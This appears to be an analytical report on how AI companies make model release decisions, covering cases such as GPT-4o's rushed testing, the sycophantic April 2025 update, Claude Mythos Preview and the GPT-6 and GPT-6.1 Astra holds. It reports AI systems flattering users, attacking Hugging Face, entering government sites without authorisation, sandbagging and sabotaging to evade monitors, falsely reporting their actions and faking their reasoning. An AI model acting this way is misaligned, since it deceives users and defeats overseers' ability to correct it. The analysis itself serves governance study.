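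The government may also lack the expertise to judge what it is blocking. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A report of one jailbreak is weak evidence, since testers can find some way around most models' safeguards. A reviewer needs to know how much effort the jailbreak took and how much harm it would allow. A reviewer who doesn't know this will tend to rely on whoever calls first. In June, the callers included the head of a competitor.

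These objections apply more to a veto without rules than to outside vetoes in general. The FDA also holds an outside veto, but it applies a legal standard and leaves a public record. Nothing comparable exists for Heron. If officials asked its chief executive to limit the release, she could not look up which test the model had failed, and her head of safety could not tell her whether the officials had found something the company had missed.

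A fairer system would give the developer a published standard, a deadline for the decision, a named official who must give written reasons, and an appeal to a court. American courts have demanded similar protections when people need official permission to publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Officials may not use the June order to set up compulsory licensing, so such a system would probably need an act of Congress.

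## What happened in actual release decisions

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared decisions about releases through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most advanced models before the public could use them. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. That version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

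Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. Keach Hagey gave a similar account in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), a Wall Street Journal extract from her book about Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She wrote that OpenAI's own directors learned the test lacked approval only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it.

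Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

The joint board had a formal veto, but Microsoft ran Bing and could alone switch on a new model. The designers of American missile silos avoided this problem by building equipment that required two keys. A software company could do the same by configuring its servers to run a new model for customers only after both approvers have signed off in the system.

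A second dispute concerned whether a model needed the joint board's review. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model could skip the review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so. This account emerged from the conflict in which the directors briefly dismissed Altman that month, and the joint board's own records are not public. Still, a company cannot review every small change to an old model as if it were new, so someone has to decide which changes need review. Whoever does so can decide a release, without appearing to, by ruling that it needs no review.

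### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that staff had to finish testing for catastrophic risks in one week to meet a date their leaders had set. Employees received invitations to the launch party before the testing began. A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, conceded that this was not the best way to do it but thought the work had been good enough. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

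Seetharaman (2024) reported in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that a later analysis found the model had exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the model's ability to change people's minds. This may overstate the problem, because OpenAI rated persuasion as a medium risk in its report on the model that August, and its rules allowed it to release models at that level.

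GPT-4o was not clearly a false release, at least by the standards OpenAI used at the time. But if the tests had gone badly, the testers would have had to ask their leaders to cancel a public event a few days away. Nobody has published what the testers recommended or who gave the final approval.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's fullest account of a bad release decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how a routine update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it too readily told users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

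The cause was in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The company then ran its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the update while the rest kept the old version. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talked to the model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

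Someone at OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease about the update. OpenAI launched it because users had liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins sending out the update |
| Friday 25 | The rollout finishes |
| Sunday 27 | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving and change its standing instructions that night |
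| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about a day |

OpenAI was able to reverse this release quickly because the model ran on its own computers and the fault was visible in ordinary conversations. A developer would have much less warning if its model helped one customer make a weapon.

The decision to launch was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, since testers presumably complain about harmless updates too. If one update in twenty would do real harm, and testers complain about 60% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones, a complaint raises the chance of harm from 5% to about 14%. The company should still hold the update if releasing a harmful one is more than about six times as bad as delaying a harmless one. That is likely when a delay would last a few weeks and the product has hundreds of millions of users.

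The A/B tests should have lowered that 14% only slightly. A favourable result is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have made the result worse, and flattery tends to make a model more popular.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. This new rule gives more weight to warnings like the one Roger Boisjoly gave before the Challenger launch, when he could not put a number on the danger. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try new versions before everyone else. But in its account, OpenAI does not identify who chose to launch the update, or whose doubts would now be enough to stop one.

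### A model that OpenAI could not take back

In 2025, a few days before OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, Sam Altman announced on X that the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release.

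OpenAI released the model that August. Its staff had first trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do with the weights. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that even this copy did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI published that conclusion, so outsiders can compare it with the decision that followed, but they still cannot tell who had asked for the delay.

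### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Apple was one of these organisations, according to MacRumors (2026). As with Heron's vetted laboratories, Anthropic was trying to let defenders use the model while keeping it from attackers.

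The restriction may have been partly a false hold. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had access to private tests that might have settled the question. It also stood to gain from being known for having a model too powerful to sell, which is a reason to be careful with any company's account of its own restraint.

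In June Anthropic released a safer version for general use. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted Dianne Penn, who led product management for Anthropic's research, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch. The government's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the model within days. Anthropic's reviewers and American officials thus reached opposite conclusions about the same safeguards, and neither has published enough for outsiders to tell who was right.

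Anthropic's policy in force by July required both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve such a release. How far the two agreed about Mythos Preview is not public. If one of them wanted a full release in April and the other refused, the case would be the best available example of a two-person approval rule preventing a launch.

### Astra, from slowdown to release

OpenAI slowed down Astra in response to its own test results. On 7 August 2026, the company told Axios that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

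Altman presented the slowdown as OpenAI keeping its word. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". But the test results were only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety.

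During the slowdown OpenAI also changed who could stop its research. If its monitoring detects that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore do not have to prove that the model is dangerous before they stop it, whereas NASA's engineers in effect had to prove danger first. The rule would be stronger if OpenAI named one of the three teams to act when the others hesitate.

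On 28 August OpenAI restarted its large training run. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It had good evidence for the Critical finding. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. In one test it had used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%, compared with over 99% for the older model. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI had other defences, including software that monitors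 for abuse and staff who can close accounts. But the calculation gives a rough idea of the risk someone would have to accept to release the model.

OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face attack, in which it gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. The older model tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work, with plans to widen access for defenders later. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most tests, but OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that its staff could monitor the new model's reasoning less reliably. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes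 commit sabotage undetected.

How to weigh those two findings against each other was a judgment about residual risk that no test could settle, and OpenAI's rules leave it to Altman or a delegate. OpenAI used "we" throughout its announcements of 1 and 3 September and did not say who made the judgment, what the SAG recommended, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had to approve. It was still carrying out a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced on 1 September that they were sufficient. The decision may have depended on that round going well, but the announcement did not make this a condition.

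Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that both companies were hoping to go public and had to reassure both investors and governments. A visible delay of a few weeks might reassure both groups. The slowdown could still have been sincere, since OpenAI lost research time because of it.

### The fate of the Preparedness team

OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report that it broke up its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) is the fullest account outside the newspaper, but it is second-hand. Goryachev wrote that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to lead the team and dissolved it about five months later. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar,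 left during the same restructuring. Senior staff in several other teams took over the testing.

Goryachev, who advises companies on governance, argued that when busy people share a duty, they put it behind any deadline assigned to a named person. Critics of committees worry about the same diffusion of responsibility, but here it occurs earlier in the process, among the people who prepare the evidence.

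Spreading the testers around could help, because people who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. By this account, the change also came before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and cancelled the next model, so it did not stop the company from finding dangers or acting on them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testing became less thorough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

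Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to exceeding its permission. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The two faults make each other worse, because a user cannot correct an unauthorised action if a false report hides it from her.

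Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

News organisations disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont called it a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff reported that the company would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. The hold on this version looks permanent, although customers may later get most of its abilities in a safer form.

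The reasons fit the rule OpenAI adopted after the flattering update, that deception can block a launch even if users would like the product. They also show the value of comparing a model with a fixed standard. GPT-6.1 Astra got more work done, so a reviewer who considered only usefulness would have judged it an improvement.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier than holding back most models, because customers already had something new to buy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and two more models the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a rival would be a harder test of the same procedure.

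The announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and the day before technology executives were due at the White House. Reece (2026), a software developer, guessed in the blog post *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* that the company had arranged the interview so that nobody would expect the model at the conference. Good timing for publicity could explain why this hold became public when others have not, but it would not mean that the safety concerns were false.

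Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear from the reports whether she made it. She may have held an informal veto, given advice that Altman accepted, or spoken for a committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not make it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the hold but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought the case for holding it was obvious. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

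### Models that may never be released

By November some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

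Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, and felt that the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. In September, Fortune (2026) had quoted another insider whose impression was different: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, warning executives would not be enough, because they may already agree and feel unable to act.

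Mills's sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so her article can't show what share of the staff hold these views. It does show serious disagreement at both companies, which neither company's public announcements would reveal.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security. It also argued that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that point, since unreleased models were involved in it.

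In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and for producing data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory versions that it never meant to release, so there may not have been a planned launch for anyone to stop.

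If companies keep more models for internal use, the most important decision will come before staff start using them. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Employees who want a better tool for their own work have some of the same reasons to approve a model as a sales team has to approve a launch, and there are no customers to notice problems.

### How these decisions became public

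| Case | Outcome | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Tested on users without the joint board's approval | A former employee, then a journalist's book |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Dispute over whether it needed review | A journalist's book |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Released after a week of risk tests | Employees who spoke to reporters |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Released, then withdrawn | Users noticed, then OpenAI explained |
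| Open-weight model, 2025 | Delayed | Altman's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted | Anthropic's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delayed, then released with limits | OpenAI's announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Held | A newspaper report with an interview from OpenAI |

Companies spoke openly about the holds, while the questionable releases mostly came to light through employees, journalists and users, as one would expect if companies publicise decisions that make them look careful. The list probably omits some poor releases that nobody leaked, and some holds too. For example, OpenAI has not identified the models involved in the two delays that Zico Kolter's committee formally requested. One therefore cannot tell from the public cases how often any company holds a model, or whether it has become more cautious.

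The cases also don't show which way of deciding works best. OpenAI had the same chief executive and gave its leadership the final decision when it hurried GPT-4o's testing in 2024, launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Over the same period, its launch rules changed, the attorneys general strengthened the board's committee, and its agents attacked another company. Any of these could explain why researchers' doubts counted for more in 2026.

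It is also hard to tell from comparing OpenAI and Anthropic whether requiring a second approval makes a company more cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI, which has a single decision-maker, slowed its most capable models. That same month Anthropic, which requires two approvals, said it would not have to pause its own if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios. A second approval would be expected to make Anthropic the more cautious company, but the two were judging different models, and OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident. In February Anthropic had also weakened its commitment to pause, so its approvers were applying a more permissive policy than a year earlier.
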